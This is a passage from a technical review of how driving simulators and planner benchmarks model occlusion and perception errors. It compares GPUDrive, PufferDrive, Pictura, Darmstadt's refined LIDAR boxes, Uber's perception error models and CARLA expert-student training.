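The error with the bonnet is "over-conservative", but other errors in the same simulator can have the opposite effect. If all boxes have the same height, a lorry 3.5 metres tall might become a box 1.5 metres tall. At the distances in the example, the roof sensor would then detect the top 35 centimetres of an adult standing behind it, even though the real lorry would hide the adult completely.

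A shared height would also change the worked example, because the child's box would be 1.5 metres tall, like the car's. The waiting car hides everything below 1.4 metres at the child's position, so the top 10 centimetres of the child's box would be visible. In general, if all boxes have the same height h and the sensor is above them, a strip of height (s − h)·(x/d − 1) is visible at the top of a box directly behind another. An agent could then detect a child who was supposed to be hidden, if a ray hit the strip.

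As in Nocturne, the missing buildings also let agents see around street corners. The clean faces of the boxes can make the nearest vehicles too easy to detect. This would mainly affect someone who used the scans to test perception software, because GPUDrive passes its observations to a driving policy and not to a separate detector.

The net effect on what an agent sees therefore depends on the scene. The agent would probably see too little on a street lined with parked cars and too much at a junction between tall buildings.

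### What the trained agents could see

LIDAR is the more realistic of GPUDrive's two sensor modes and also the faster one, although simulators usually give up realism to gain speed. Kazemkhani and colleagues measured a peak of 2.3 million agent steps per second with the radius mode, and LIDAR was about three times faster, depending on the scenes. The radius mode goes through nearby objects one by one, while the graphics processor speeds up ray casting.

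The peak figure counts every road user in the scene, including parked cars. The rate was around 200,000 steps per second for only the agents that have to move to reach their goals. LIDAR's advantage may also shrink during training, because a neural network has to process 3,000 ray returns at each step instead of a short list of vehicles.

Kazemkhani and colleagues trained agents that reached 95 per cent of their goals in 1,000 scenes after 15 hours. They do not state outright which observation mode these agents used, but their picture of an agent's view suggests the radius mode, because it shows the road points within 50 metres and the relative positions of the other agents. When they compared GPUDrive's speed with Nocturne's, they gave the agents in both simulators the same observations and field of view, but they do not specify either.

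The same laboratory's next study, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, also used GPUDrive, and its account of what agents observe within their 50-metre circle includes no blocking of the view. In 10,000 scenes not seen in training, these agents reached 99.8 per cent of their goals, and fewer than 0.8 per cent collided or left the road. The team describes this as solving the scenes "under partial observability". The agents' view had a limited range, but other vehicles did not block it. The team also left out pedestrians and cyclists.

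The warning about over-conservative LIDAR probably does not apply to the best-known GPUDrive agents. They observe too much within their radius, so the bias is in the opposite direction.

Kazemkhani and colleagues call their agents "extremely aggressive about reaching their goals" and suggest using them to test driving software against unusual traffic. The reward is enough to explain this aggression, since the agents earned a reward for reaching the goal and received no penalty for collisions. The observation mode may also contribute, because an agent that can see through parked cars has less reason to slow down beside them.

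### The case for leaving detail out

Kazemkhani and colleagues built GPUDrive to study behaviour, coordination and control, so they reduced the visual detail. Other simulators, such as CARLA, already serve perception researchers. The gain in speed was large, with agents in GPUDrive learning to solve ten scenes in under three minutes, compared with about ten hours in Nocturne.

This argument works well for questions that don't depend on hidden road users, such as how two drivers in plain sight of each other decide who goes first. It is weaker if the trained agents later act as traffic in a safety test, because many dangerous situations arise when one driver can't see another. Since the LIDAR mode produced observations faster than the radius mode, simulator speed alone can't justify ignoring occlusion.

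Later work mostly kept GPUDrive's speed but dropped its simulated LIDAR. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that began as a rebuilt GPUDrive. On the same graphics card, agents trained at 2,000 steps per second in Nocturne, 50,000 in GPUDrive and 320,000 in PufferDrive. To reach 80 per cent of their goals, they needed about 48 hours in Nocturne, 1.7 hours in GPUDrive and 4 minutes in PufferDrive.

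According to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide*, an agent receives the position, width, length, heading and speed of other road users within 50 metres, but not their height. The guide describes neither a LIDAR mode nor a view cone. The simulator no longer has excess occlusion because it no longer models occlusion at all. PufferDrive 2.0 also does not support overpasses, which the developers plan to add in a later version.

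The human drivers in the recordings did have blocked views, which may create a mismatch when agents learn from them. An agent that sees an empty road behind a lorry cannot tell why the human slowed down there. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained PufferDrive agents that also had to stay close to recorded human driving. Thirty minutes of recordings reduced the rate of at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from copying people's caution near obstructions, but the experiment did not separate this from other human habits.

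The missing occlusion matters more when the aim is to drive a real car. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a modified PufferDrive to train driving software for the Estonian city of Tartu. The software observes the 63 nearest objects within 100 metres. The team removed the labels that distinguish pedestrians from vehicles because the perception software on their real car does not distinguish them. They did not describe a similar change for objects that the real car could not see.

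Their tests in CARLA could not expose this difference, because the software also received the true state of all traffic there. But they ran into another problem with boxes. A light pole's arm reaches out above the road, so the pole's bounding box in CARLA extends over the lane. Software that treats the box as solid then finds an obstacle where a car could drive underneath.

### When a blocked view makes agents more careful

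The simulator *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) restores occlusion. It is built on PufferDrive and gives each agent four simulated cameras, which show other road users as plain coloured cuboids that hide whatever is behind them. Walls can also hide road users, which makes up for the missing buildings. The team trained an agent called Alberti on these images and compared it with agents that received a list of nearby road users, including hidden ones.

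In one experiment, the team removed a single nearby road user from a frozen scene and measured how much the agent's probability of braking changed. They did this 88,000 times across 16 scenes. Alberti reacted less to the removal when more of the road user had been hidden, and did not react at all when the road user had been completely hidden. The all-seeing agent still reacted to the removal of completely hidden people and cars, which no sensor on a real vehicle could have detected.

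The team then let each agent take over the same car as it neared a blind corner, with another vehicle approaching out of sight. Alberti slowed before the corner. Once the hidden vehicle came into view, the two agents braked at similar rates, so Alberti's extra safety margin came from its lower speed beforehand. At similar corners with no hidden vehicle, Alberti was just as careful, while the all-seeing agent accelerated.

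This is the best evidence so far that a "conservative" observation does not necessarily produce a test that overstates the danger. Like the cautious planner described earlier, Alberti learned to slow down whenever something blocks its view. Exaggerated blocking may lower the collision rate of software that slows down in this way and raise the rate of software that doesn't.

The agents' view also matters when they serve as traffic in tests of other software. All-seeing agents may brake for an automated vehicle before it emerges from behind a lorry, which would prevent conflicts that real drivers could not foresee. Agents with an exaggerated blind spot may creep past every parked car, which would also prevent conflicts. Seeing too much or too little could therefore make a test easier, although neither experiment measured this directly.

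Pictura's own boxes may hide more than real vehicles would. Its front camera is 1.49 metres above the ground. From that height, in the example with the waiting car, the top 32 centimetres of the child would be visible over a real bonnet, but a 1.5-metre cuboid would hide the child completely. Some of Alberti's caution may therefore be a response to excess occlusion. Testing this would require repeating the training with more accurate vehicle shapes.

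The overall collision rates do not show which kind of view is safer. The table gives the share of vehicles with an at-fault collision, first on the CARLA training maps and then on street layouts from the Waymo recordings.

| Agent's observations | CARLA maps, medium traffic | Waymo layouts, full traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images (Alberti) | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| All nearby road users, with their speeds | 4.3% | 1.5% |
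| All nearby road users, without their speeds | 3.7% | 2.9% |

Alberti had the most collisions on the CARLA maps and the fewest on the Waymo layouts. Yin and colleagues attribute this reversal to the form of the data, since rendered images look much the same in both places but measurements such as lane spacing and the speeds of other cars differ. Occlusion therefore probably did not cause the reversal. The agent without speeds also lacked two measurements of its own position in the lane. It had fewer collisions than the fully informed agent on one set of streets and more on the other, so removing information had no consistent effect.

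The effect of a blocked view also depends on which road users it hides. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), researchers let a trained agent in GPUDrive see only one of the other vehicles on a motorway. The agent drove almost as well as with a full view when it saw the vehicle ahead that it had to pass, but worse when it saw only a vehicle behind it that had no bearing on its route. Both conditions hid the same number of vehicles, so a count of hidden road users would not have predicted the difference.

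Simulating occlusion no longer has to slow a simulator down much. Pictura runs at up to 500,000 agent steps per second on a single high-end processor, and drawing the images takes only about a tenth of each training round. Learning from images still takes a lot of computing power, though. Yin and colleagues used 32 such processors to train Alberti and four for each of the all-seeing agents.

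## The Darmstadt experiments: box-based occlusion checked against real LIDAR

The calculation with the waiting car shows how a box can hide a child whom a real sensor would detect over the bonnet. Linnhoff, Rosenberger and Winner, of the Institute of Automotive Engineering (FZD) at TU Darmstadt, studied this kind of error in an experiment with stationary objects, described in *Refining Object-Based Lidar Sensor Modeling* (2021). They tested simple object-based LIDAR models, which work from a list of objects instead of their detailed surfaces. The models failed, so the team developed a more accurate kind of box.

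### Refined boxes for partly hidden objects

Linnhoff and colleagues write that the experiment "falsified" the simple models, a word that has a precise meaning in this group. Rosenberger, Wendler and colleagues argue in *Towards a Generally Accepted Validation Methodology for Sensor Models* (2019) that nobody can prove a sensor model valid for every situation. A tester can only compare it with systematically chosen real measurements and keep using it as long as it passes. One clear failure is therefore enough to reject a model for a given purpose, but it doesn't show how often the model would fail in ordinary traffic or whether the failure would change a planner's decision.

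The team then designed "refined bounding boxes" and used them to calculate which objects hide which. For the waiting car, using a 1.0-metre box for the bonnet and a separate 1.5-metre box for the rest would let the roof sensor see the top 42 centimetres of the child again. Each ray then needs two box tests instead of one. A detailed 3D model of the same car may contain tens of thousands of triangles. A search tree like Nocturne's lets a program skip most of them, but the program still has to do more work than with two boxes.

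Linnhoff and colleagues checked the refined boxes against an advanced ray-tracing simulation. The boxes needed significantly less computing time, which the team presents as a challenge to the idea that ray tracing is the "magic bullet" for LIDAR simulation.

The experiments compared the objects that the two simulations reported, not the points. For example, the simulations agreed if both reported a half-hidden car of the same length in the same place. This comparison is sensible for testing a planner, but testing a detector requires accurate points, which matching object lists do not guarantee. The reference was also a simulation, so the comparison could not reveal an error that both models shared.

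The comparison covered one cause of perception errors, partial occlusion, which the team considers highly relevant. Fewer pulses reach a partly hidden vehicle, and the perception software may then report it as too short, misplace it or miss it. The number of pulses lost depends largely on the outlines and positions of the objects, so a better box can reproduce much of the effect. Errors caused by a wet road or a reflective number plate would need a different model.

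FZD released its LIDAR and radar models as open source. According to FZD's *Open source radar and lidar sensor system models* (2022), testers can compile them into standard units for use in other simulation programs, so another laboratory could repeat the comparison with its own sensor and vehicles.

### What a vehicle classifier needs from the points

A simulator can safely leave out any point-cloud property that the software under test doesn't use. In *Data-driven Derivation of Requirements for a Lidar Sensor Model*, Holder, Rosenberger and colleagues (2018) looked for properties not used by software that sorts objects into cars, trucks, trailers, motorbikes, bicycles and others.

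The Darmstadt team drove a car with three Ibeo LUX scanners, each with only four scan layers, on a motorway and in city traffic, and recorded 3,136 objects. A second motorway drive on another route added 748. The team assigned the LIDAR points to objects by hand so that errors in separating one object from the next could not affect the results.

The team calculated 89 features for each object. Some were geometric, such as length and width, some were statistical, such as the spread of the points, and others came from the sensor itself, such as the echo-pulse width, which measures how drawn out the reflected pulse is. The team then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on different sets of features. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

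| Number of features | What the classifier could use | Accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | Everything | 94% | 3.1 |
| 34 | No echo-pulse width | 93.5% | 4.2 |
| 20 | Only the simple ones | 93.7% | 2.9 |
| 16 | Only the simple ones, minus echo-pulse width | 92% | 3.4 |

Holder and colleagues conclude that simple geometry is sufficient in many cases and that a sensor model doesn't need to simulate echo-pulse width. They note that the drop in accuracy from 94 to 92 per cent is only about 60 per cent of a standard deviation. However, errors rose by a third, from 6 to 8 per cent of objects, and the results varied too much between the ten tests to show whether that increase is real. The classes were also very uneven in size, so a rare class could become much harder to recognise with little effect on overall accuracy.

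The finding about geometry makes accurate occlusion more important. A sensor model can be crude in many ways and still work for this classifier, but it has to hide the right part of the car. The most useful features included what the team calls naive length and width, the extent of the visible points along each axis, which did better than estimates of the vehicle's true dimensions. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is seen from the side, and a real obstacle hides 1 metre of it while the obstacle's simulated box hides 2 metres. The naive length is then 2.5 metres in the simulator instead of 3.5.

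Removing a feature also differs from simulating it incorrectly. Holder and colleagues retrained their classifier each time they removed features, so it could learn to rely on the remaining ones. A finished classifier that receives a false length from a simulator can't adjust in this way. The study used only real data, so it did not measure the effect of such errors. Holder and colleagues also caution that their findings don't transfer directly to high-resolution LIDARs, which capture much more of an object's shape than four layers can.

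### How the group validates a sensor model

Rosenberger and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure. The tester first identifies which data the software under test takes in, such as a point cloud or an object list. The tester then lists the phenomena that occur in real data of that kind and works out how sensitive the software is to each one. The tester waits until after these steps to decide whether to model a phenomenon statistically or with physics, and how accurate the model must be.

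Rosenberger and colleagues give tracking and classification software as an example of the sensitivity step. It is mostly insensitive to noise in the points but highly sensitive to the length and width of the L that a car's two visible sides form when seen from above. Excess occlusion shortens an arm of that L.

To compare the model with reality, the group adapted a method that the engineer Viehof had developed for models of vehicle motion. The team first uses a sensitivity analysis to find the scenarios in which the model is most likely to fail. It then drives each scenario several times, records where everything is, and repeats the runs in simulation. The model does well if its results fall within the range of the real ones. The team excludes scenarios it used to tune the model.

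Rosenberger and colleagues add that testers may want a worst-case simulation, in which case the two ranges should not simply match. But excess occlusion is a risky way to make a test harder, because it may make the test easier for cautious software like the agent Alberti.

The group tested part of the method in a car park with four parked cars, two small columns, a wall and another obstacle. The test car drove towards a parking space at under 10 km/h and stopped for a pedestrian with a shopping trolley. In one view, cuboid obstacles partly hid the front corners of two cars. Judged by eye, the simulated points resembled the real ones well for one car and less well for the other.

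To quantify these impressions, the team divided the space into cells and calculated the occupied cells ratio, which is the share of cells with real points that also contained simulated points. A perfect score is 1. The score tended to fall as the average distance to the objects grew, and Rosenberger and colleagues conclude that none of the simulations they inspected meets a requirement for high overlap at long range.

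This is weak evidence about occlusion, because small position errors can sharply lower the score. The team knew the objects' positions only to within about 10 centimetres, roughly the size of a cell. Suppose the points on the side of a parked car fill a row of 45 cells. If the simulated car is 10 centimetres too far away, all its points land in the next row and the score is 0. If the car is in the right place but an oversized box hides 2 metres of it, 25 cells still match and the score is 0.56. A harmless shift can therefore score lower than a serious occlusion error. Rosenberger and colleagues recommend cells at least ten times larger than the position error, which here would mean at least a metre.

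The ratio falls when a simulated box hides something that the real sensor detected, but not when the simulator adds points in places that were hidden from the real sensor. A simulator in which cars didn't block the LIDAR at all could therefore score well.

*MR-LiDAR* (2026), a benchmark for roadside LIDARs, measures occlusion more directly, as the share of an object's points that it removes. Random position errors of 10 centimetres changed this share by no more than 3.5 percentage points. With four LIDAR configurations, the target came back into view at nearly the same position, 8.86 metres with a spread of 0.55 metres. This supports the idea that occlusion depends mainly on geometry and much less on the sensor, although the benchmark did not test box models.

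The group later developed better measures of its own. The Darmstadt dissertation *Metrics for Specification, Validation, and Uncertainty Prediction for Credibility in Simulation* (2023) introduces the double validation metric, which compares the distribution of a simulated quantity with that of the real measurements. The metric gives the model's bias and its error in scatter as separate numbers, so a tester could see, for example, that a simulated car is on average 30 centimetres too short and that its length varies too little. The method repeats the simulation with slightly different positions to account for uncertainty about where the objects really were. Elster (2024) has since applied the metric to a radar model.

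### Vehicles that fill their boxes poorly

Refined boxes work best for vehicles that a few boxes can describe. *Towards Flexible 3D Perception* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2024) gives a crane as a counterexample. Its boom extends far beyond the cab, which leaves much of the box around the crane empty. Software that works with boxes treats the whole space as impassable, as it did with the arm of the light pole in CARLA.

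In a box-based sensor model, that empty space also blocks the view. Suppose a crane's boom extends 4 metres in front of its cab, 2.5 metres above the ground, and the sensor views it from the side at a distance of 12 metres. A pedestrian is walking behind the boom, 15 metres from the sensor. The real sensor detects the whole pedestrian under the boom. In the simulator, the box casts a shadow 5 metres wide at that distance, which the pedestrian takes 3.3 seconds to cross at 1.5 metres per second, compared with 0.83 seconds for the bonnet.

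A second box for the boom would solve this if the box could tilt. A boom 10 metres long and 0.8 metres thick, raised at 45 degrees, fills only about 14 per cent of an upright rectangle drawn around it. The simulator would also need the boom's angle, which a list of positions, sizes and speeds doesn't contain.

Zheng and colleagues propose describing each object with a grid of small cells that are either occupied or free. They build the grids from real LIDAR data by combining the points recorded inside an object's box over time. They designed the grids for perception software, but a simulator could also cast rays at them. The cells would have to be small, because the 40-centimetre cells that other researchers often use for whole scenes would raise the waiting car's bonnet from 1.0 to 1.2 metres. The roof sensor would then see only the top 18 centimetres of the child instead of the top 42.

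The differences between ordinary cars and their boxes affect more than occlusion. Krämer, in *LiDAR-Based Object Tracking and Shape Estimation* (2020), considers a box a reasonable approximation of an average car seen from above, but the side profile causes more trouble. When the car carrying the sensor pitches, a beam that was hitting the rear bumper of the car ahead may instead hit the pillar beside its rear window, over a metre further away. Tracking software can mistake this jump in distance for movement.

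A simulator with box-shaped cars would hide the problem. If the rear of the box is 20 metres ahead, tilting a horizontal beam by one degree moves the point it hits up or down by 35 centimetres but changes the measured distance by only 3 millimetres. Tracking would therefore be easier in the simulator than on the road.

Krämer also replaced the box inside the tracking software with more detailed shapes and tested them on more than 1.5 hours of recorded vehicle movements. Modelling the surface precisely improved the motion estimates by up to 30 to 40 per cent. The improvement shows how much information a box discards, though it doesn't measure any simulator's bias.

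### Effects that no box contains

Some LIDAR detections fall outside the shape of any vehicle. For *Analysis of Environmental Influences for Simulation of Active Perception Sensors* (2023), Linnhoff recorded fog, rain and snow with stationary LIDARs over six months. Vehicles also drove over artificially wetted road on a proving ground, at different speeds and water depths. Because the spray behind them was turbulent, it produced clusters of points in the air.

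Neither a refined box nor ray tracing against a detailed model of a dry car would produce these clusters. Linnhoff therefore built separate statistical models that add false points in the air and weaken or delete points from the basic LIDAR model. In *Simulating Road Spray Effects in Automotive Lidar Sensor Models* (2022), Linnhoff, Scheuble and colleagues had earlier presented a spray model that conforms to the Open Simulation Interface.

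Simulating bright reflections requires a further addition to the model. Dudzik, Roschani and colleagues (2025) developed a LIDAR model that includes ambient light, echo-pulse width and blooming, in which a strong reflection, for instance from a number plate, creates points around the real object. They set its parameters from optical measurements in the laboratory. Holder and colleagues could omit echo-pulse width because their classifier hardly needed it. Testing software that uses pulse width to separate spray from solid objects would require a simulation that includes it, even if the surrounding objects were modelled as simple shapes.

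## Perfect object lists: Uber's planner tests and CARLA's privileged expert

Many planner tests skip sensing and give the planner a perfect object list. More accurate boxes don't change what such a planner can observe, because the simulator casts no rays at them.

Two experiments show how complete object lists can affect planning and training. Researchers at Uber compared the plans that planners produced from perfect lists with those they produced from real detector outputs for the same recorded scenes. In a later CARLA study, an expert driver with a perfect list trained driving software that had to rely on sensors.

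### Imitating the detector instead of the sensor

Wong and colleagues wanted to test planners realistically without simulating a sensor. Their recordings contained both LIDAR data and the true boxes of the road users. They ran the LIDAR data through PnPNet, a detection and forecasting system, to get the list of road users that a planner would have received on the road. Each entry in such a list gives a road user's type, its box seen from above and a forecast of its path over the next three seconds. The researchers then built five models that turn the true list into an imitation of PnPNet's list.

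NoNoise adds no errors. It passes on every road user's true box and true future path, as most planner tests do.

GaussianNoise shifts, resizes and turns each box by random amounts drawn from a bell curve, and shifts the forecast positions in the same way. It also deletes boxes at random, as often as the real system missed road users. MultimodalNoise does the same with a mixture of eight bell curves fitted to the real errors. A mixture suits errors that fall into separate groups, such as those at a junction, where a car may go straight or turn.

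ActorNoise is a small neural network that computes the errors for each road user from that user's box and movement. It can give a parked car smaller forecasting errors than a turning car, and a different chance of going undetected.

ContextNoise uses the whole scene. A convolutional neural network takes a stack of top-down images of the boxes over time, the map, and occlusion masks, which mark the areas hidden from the vehicle, and produces a new set of boxes and forecasts. ContextNoise is the only one of the five that can output a box for a road user who isn't there.

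Most of the results come from ATG4D, a collection of 6,500 recordings from North American cities, each 25 seconds long. The team trained PnPNet on 2,500 of them and the imitation models on another 2,500. PnPNet would probably have made unusually few mistakes on its own training scenes, leaving the imitation models fewer to learn from.

### Which collisions the simulated lists reproduced

The team first compared the object lists directly. They calculated average precision (AP) by treating PnPNet's real output as the truth, so a simulated list scored well if it contained the same boxes, including PnPNet's mistakes.

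They then gave the lists to two planners. PLT chooses a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and a path. ACC is an adaptive cruise control that adjusts its speed to the car ahead. For each scenario, the team measured the distance between the plan made from the simulated list and the plan made from PnPNet's real output. They also recorded whether the vehicle collided with anything within three seconds.

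Recall is the share of the collisions with real output that also occurred with the simulated list. Overlap is the IoU of the two sets of collisions, meaning the number of scenarios that ended in a collision with both lists divided by the number that did with either. The table shows the results for PLT, including false collisions, which occurred only with the simulated list and are calculated here from the published recall and overlap.

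| Simulated list | AP for vehicles | Distance between plans after 3 s | Recall of collisions | Overlap | False collisions per 100 real-output collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoNoise | 56.9% | 9.5 cm | 58.2% | 52.9% | 10 |
| GaussianNoise | 0.4% | 15.9 cm | 92.7% | 34.5% | 169 |
| MultimodalNoise | 12.1% | 18.0 cm | 93.6% | 25.2% | 271 |
| ActorNoise | 70.4% | 7.0 cm | 63.6% | 57.6% | 10 |
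| ContextNoise | 82.3% | 5.6 cm | 74.3% | 65.1% | 14 |

With perfect lists, the test missed 42 of every 100 collisions and added 10 others, so the total was about a third too low. With ContextNoise, the total was 12 per cent too low. As expected, the perfect lists biased the test result by making the planner look safer than it was.

For ACC, recall was 32.4 per cent with perfect lists and 74.1 per cent with ContextNoise. The 32.4 per cent figure is doubtful because Wong and colleagues also report an overlap of 52.9 per cent for the same lists. Overlap cannot exceed recall, since it divides the same matches by an equal or larger number, so at least one of the two figures appears to be a misprint. In a separate set of 500 validation scenarios, ACC's recall was 53.3 per cent with perfect lists and 82.3 per cent with ContextNoise. The advantage of ContextNoise is therefore well supported, but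 its size for ACC is uncertain.

The AP column slightly exaggerates the differences between the models. Calculating AP requires a confidence score for each box, and only ActorNoise and ContextNoise produce one, so the team ranked the other models' boxes at random. NoNoise and ActorNoise both matched 82.9 per cent of PnPNet's vehicles, so much of ActorNoise's lead in AP probably comes from the ranking.

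### Why random noise found almost every collision

GaussianNoise reproduced 92.7 per cent of the collisions PLT had with real detector output, far more than ContextNoise, but it also produced 169 false collisions for every 100 real ones. In total, PLT collided about 2.6 times as often as it did with real detector output. High recall alone does not show that simulated noise is accurate, because a test that reported a collision in every scenario would have a recall of 100 per cent. GaussianNoise also left PLT's planned positions further from those it planned with real detector output than no noise did.

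The size of the errors is one likely reason. Wong and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution, N(0, 0.1). If 0.1 is the variance, as is usual in this notation, a typical position error is 32 centimetres and a typical width error makes a 2-metre-wide car 2.7 metres wide. When both errors push the same side of the car outward, that side moves by almost 70 centimetres, which could put a car from the next lane in the planner's way.

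Random deletion probably matters too. PnPNet missed about 6 per cent of vehicles in the validation scenarios, and GaussianNoise matches that rate. But real detectors mostly miss distant or partly hidden objects, while GaussianNoise is just as likely to delete a car in plain view directly ahead. A cruise control that loses the car ahead may speed up and hit it.

### What the comparison leaves open

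The perfect lists in this experiment contained each road user's true box and also its true path for the next three seconds, which no real system could know. The three PLT collisions that Wong and colleagues illustrate all happened because PnPNet forecast a path wrongly. The recall of 58.2 per cent therefore reflects both perfect detection and perfect forecasting. A test with true boxes and ordinary forecasts would probably have reproduced more of the collisions.

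The errors also made little difference to most plans. With perfect lists, PLT chose a different manoeuvre in only 0.18 per cent of scenarios, and its position after three seconds differed by less than 10 centimetres on average. A tester who looked only at these averages might conclude that perfect lists were good enough.

ContextNoise kept its advantage in 500 staged scenarios from a test track, which were unlike its training data. It reproduced 90.4 per cent of PLT's collisions there, compared with 72.8 per cent for perfect lists. But when the team trained it on only 125 recordings, its lists predicted ACC's path less accurately than perfect lists did. ContextNoise also imitates one version of one detector, so testers would have to retrain it after any major change to the detector.

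### Why the occlusion masks added little

Wong and colleagues describe occlusion as an important source of systematic errors. In one example, PnPNet misclassified partly hidden pedestrians as a parked vehicle, and ContextNoise reproduced the error. But when they added ContextNoise's inputs one at a time, the occlusion masks hardly helped. Adding them to the boxes raised AP from 85.0 to 85.5 per cent for vehicles and from 59.9 to 61.7 per cent for cyclists, but lowered it from 64.0 to 63.8 per cent for pedestrians. The distance between plans stayed at 4.7 centimetres for PLT and fell from 15.0 to 14.4 centimetres for ACC. Adding the map then raised AP for pedestrians to 68.6 per cent and reduced PLT's distance to 4.2 centimetres.

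The occlusion masks add little information because the network already receives every box and its position relative to the vehicle, so it can learn that a pedestrian directly behind a van is hard to detect. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that occlusion hardly affects detection.

The masks also ignore height, as in Nocturne, because the team cast the rays in two dimensions. They would mark the child behind the waiting car in the earlier example as hidden, even though the real LIDAR that supplied PnPNet's input could detect the child over the bonnet. If such mismatches were common in the training data, the network would learn to give the masks little weight. Masks that accounted for height might have helped more.

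As in Nocturne, the recordings lack any road user who stayed hidden from the recording car the whole time, so the experiment could show the effect of partial or brief occlusion, but not of complete and lasting occlusion.

### Other models of perception error

Researchers call models like these perception error models. *CoPEM* (2022) gives the general form as

PEM(W) ≈ W + E

where W is the true state of the world and E is the error, which may shift an object or remove it from the list. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such models to nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They used them to test the open-source driving software Apollo with imitated camera, LIDAR and combined systems, and found that the tests exposed weaknesses in the usual measures of perception quality.

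One such weakness concerns timing. Suppose a detector that runs ten times a second misses a pedestrian ten times in ten seconds. Its recall is 90 per cent whether the misses are spread out or consecutive, but consecutive misses hide the pedestrian from the planner for a full second, rather than a tenth of a second at a time. Many error models are therefore sequential, according to a short survey in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023).

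*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network that imitates modern detectors more faithfully than earlier error models did. In a stress test of a planner that had learned from human driving, the network produced realistic errors that raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85 per cent. Because this is the maximum increase under stress, it can't be used to estimate how much perfect object lists understate collisions in ordinary traffic.

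### A CARLA expert that reacted to hidden road users

A complete object list can also cause problems in training. Researchers who use CARLA often train driving software in two stages. First, an expert program with a perfect object list drives many routes. Then a student program, which receives only simulated sensor data, learns to copy the expert. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) investigated in *LEAD* whether the expert's extra information made its driving harder to copy.

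In the earlier example of a pedestrian in front of a van, the expert would brake before the pedestrian came into view. The student's training images would show a stopped van and an empty road while the expert braked for no visible reason. This is the imitation gap that Grislain and colleagues studied, except that here the demonstrator is a program whose inputs researchers can change.

The expert also had exact speeds and accelerations for all other vehicles, so it could drive through small gaps without a collision. A student that copied it using rougher estimates might collide.

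Nguyen and colleagues modified PDM-Lite, an existing rule-based expert, to match what the student can observe. The new expert ignores moving road users outside the student's camera view, with allowances for their size, the weather and the time of day. It considers only the traffic lights in view and keeps to the typical speed of nearby traffic if that is below the speed limit.

Other changes make the expert drive as if it were less certain. It brakes near visible hazards even if it predicts no collision, and slows down at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the approaching vehicles as larger than they are.

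The team trained the same student software on equal amounts of driving from each expert and tested it on two CARLA benchmarks. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Driving scores in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100, and each student score is an average over three separately trained models.

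| Driver | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the original expert | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Student of the new expert | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Original expert | 73 | 97.0 |
| New expert | 73 | 96.8 |

The student improved by 51 per cent on the long routes but only slightly on the short ones. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because penalties multiply along a route. If the short-route gain on Bench2Drive applied to each 150-metre stretch of a 2-kilometre route, it would compound to only about 24 per cent, so the long routes probably also contain more situations where the new expert's example helps.

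The expert's own score stayed the same, but its driving changed. On Longest6 v2, the new expert completed 93 per cent of the route on average instead of 100, so it must have lost less of its score to infractions. On Bench2Drive, it finished 96.6 per cent of routes without an infraction, up from 92.3 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues changed both what the expert could observe and how cautiously it drove, so the experiment can't show how much of the student's gain came from visibility. To separate the two effects, they would need to train another student on an expert that drives more cautiously but still reacts to hidden road users.

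The results are also evidence about training, not testing, because both students took the same tests with the same kind of simulated sensor data (CARLA's LIDAR has errors of its own). The gap between the expert's score of 73 and the student's 34 doesn't measure the advantage of a perfect list either, because the student copies the expert imperfectly. Later changes to the student's design, training data and sensors raised its score to 62.

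The team also used CARLA data to help train software for benchmarks based on real recordings. Scores rose modestly, for example from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1. However, this training used only CARLA's perception labels, not the expert's driving, so the improvement doesn't show that the changes to the expert carry over to real roads.

### What current benchmarks give the planner

nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, contains 1,282 hours of driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, explain that its object lists come from software that processed the recordings afterwards. For each moment, this software could use later sensor data as well as earlier data, so its boxes are much more accurate than those of a detector running in a moving car. The team also left out night drives and heavy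 rain, which would have made the lists less accurate.

A nuPlan planner may therefore receive the position of a car that a live detector would have briefly lost behind a lorry. The object list also omits road users that the recording car never detected, as in Nocturne.

Karnchanachari and colleagues tested the effect of less accurate boxes by adding random errors to their size, position and heading, scaled to the differences between live and later detections. On nuPlan's scale from 0 to 1, the score of a learned planner called UrbanDriver fell from 0.67 to 0.64. A version trained on the noisy boxes lost only 0.01, but it started from a lower score of 0.60. The noise altered boxes without removing any or adding false ones, so we can infer little from the small losses about the effect of missed road users.

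Waymax (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) also gives the planner a complete object list by default. Its standard observation contains the other road users, converted to the planner's own coordinates, and a reduced set of road points. Researchers can replace it with a function that hides part of the scene, as Grislain and colleagues did. Its developers do not intend to add simulated sensors, because they built Waymax to study behaviour.

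Recent revisions of nuPlan have mainly changed the traffic and the choice of scenarios. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reviews several, including interPlan, which adds 80 hand-designed scenarios with more cautious and more assertive drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025) makes the surrounding traffic react more realistically. Rule-based planners scored lower with the new traffic and learned planners scored higher, so a simplification outside the sensor model had favoured rule-based planners.

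New driving systems still rely on complete object lists. *Patronus* (2026) presents a system that reads exact positions and speeds from the simulator and removes only the road users more than 60 metres away, so it can react to a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. The paper acknowledges this and calls its scores an upper bound on what the system could achieve with real sensors.

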